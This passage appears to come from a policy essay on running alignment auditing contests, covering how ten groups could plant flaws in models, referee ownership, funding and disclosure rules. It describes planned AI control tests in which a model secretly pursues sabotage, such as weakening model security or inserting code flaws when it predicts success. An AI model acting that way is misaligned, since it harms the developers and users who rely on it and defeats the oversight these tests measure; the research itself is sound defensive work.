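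For an auditing contest, a referee could commission ten university groups to make flawed models. Each group would know only the flaws it planted. A government laboratory or an independent non-profit would hold all the models and run the entries. If one group leaked its answers, it would compromise only a tenth of the test. The referee might notice the leak, because a competitor with the answers would do unusually well on that group's models. The referee could then remove those models and recalculate the ranking.

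This would also give the suite more variety. How researchers plant a flaw strongly affects which tools can find it, so ten groups using different methods would make a fairer test than one group using one. Each group could still enter the contest if the referee scored it only on the other groups' models.

Dividing the roles makes errors harder to correct, because the people who run the test may not understand an instance as well as its maker does. The contract should therefore let the referee inspect, repair and publish any instance, and require makers to answer questions about it. The referee should also own the instances. Epoch AI needed OpenAI's permission to share problems, which shows how a sponsor's ownership can keep potential reviewers from seeing the problems.

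Money from AI companies would be less of a problem if it went into a common fund. Each company would commit a fixed sum for several years, whatever its results, and would get no early access and no vote on individual tests. A government or foundation should cover enough of the budget that the suite could continue if one company withdrew. Companies could also donate computing time, as long as the secret models stayed off their servers.

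The referee would have to decide how much winners must reveal. In the Virtual Cell Challenge, a contest to predict how cells respond when researchers silence a gene, the non-profit Arc Institute lets entrants keep their code private to encourage companies to take part. CASP requires a written description of every method and gives no recognition without one. Alignment needs at least CASP's rule, since a method that only its inventor can use would do little to make other companies' models safer. A company could still enter and keep its method secret, but it would be left out of the official ranking.

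### Current funding and plans

Most support for alignment suites so far has gone into building them. The Center for AI Safety's SafeBench offered prizes for new benchmarks, and Anthropic's fellowship programme helped produce AuditBench and the weak-to-strong sandbox. Prizes and fellowships suit a project with an end date, but they don't normally pay for years of new instances and corrections.

AISI has the most detailed public list of what it wants built next. Besides the oversight benchmarks in its agenda, it asks for tests of AI control, meaning safety measures that are meant to work even if a model is trying to get around them. Each test would give a model an ordinary job, such as writing software, and a harmful side task that it might attempt in secret, such as weakening the security around a company's models. One team would try to make the sabotage succeed, and another would try to prevent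 it without losing the useful work.

AISI sets three conditions for these tests:

- Leading models must be reasonably good at the ordinary job and weaker ones much worse, because otherwise a developer could avoid the danger by using a weaker model that it trusts.
- The side task must not need any tool or permission that the job doesn't, or the defenders could simply flag its use.
- The organiser must be able to tell both teams what the possible side tasks are.

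The last condition makes a shared contest more practical, since the organiser would have to keep only the particular attempts secret, not the types of sabotage.

AISI also suggests getting more realistic instances by giving people a coding assistant and sometimes replacing its model with one that tries to insert security flaws when it predicts that it will succeed. Researchers would know when they had switched the models, so they could measure how often users and monitoring systems caught the sabotage. A maintainer could repeat the study each year with new projects and models, provided that participants consented and someone removed the flaws before anyone used the code.
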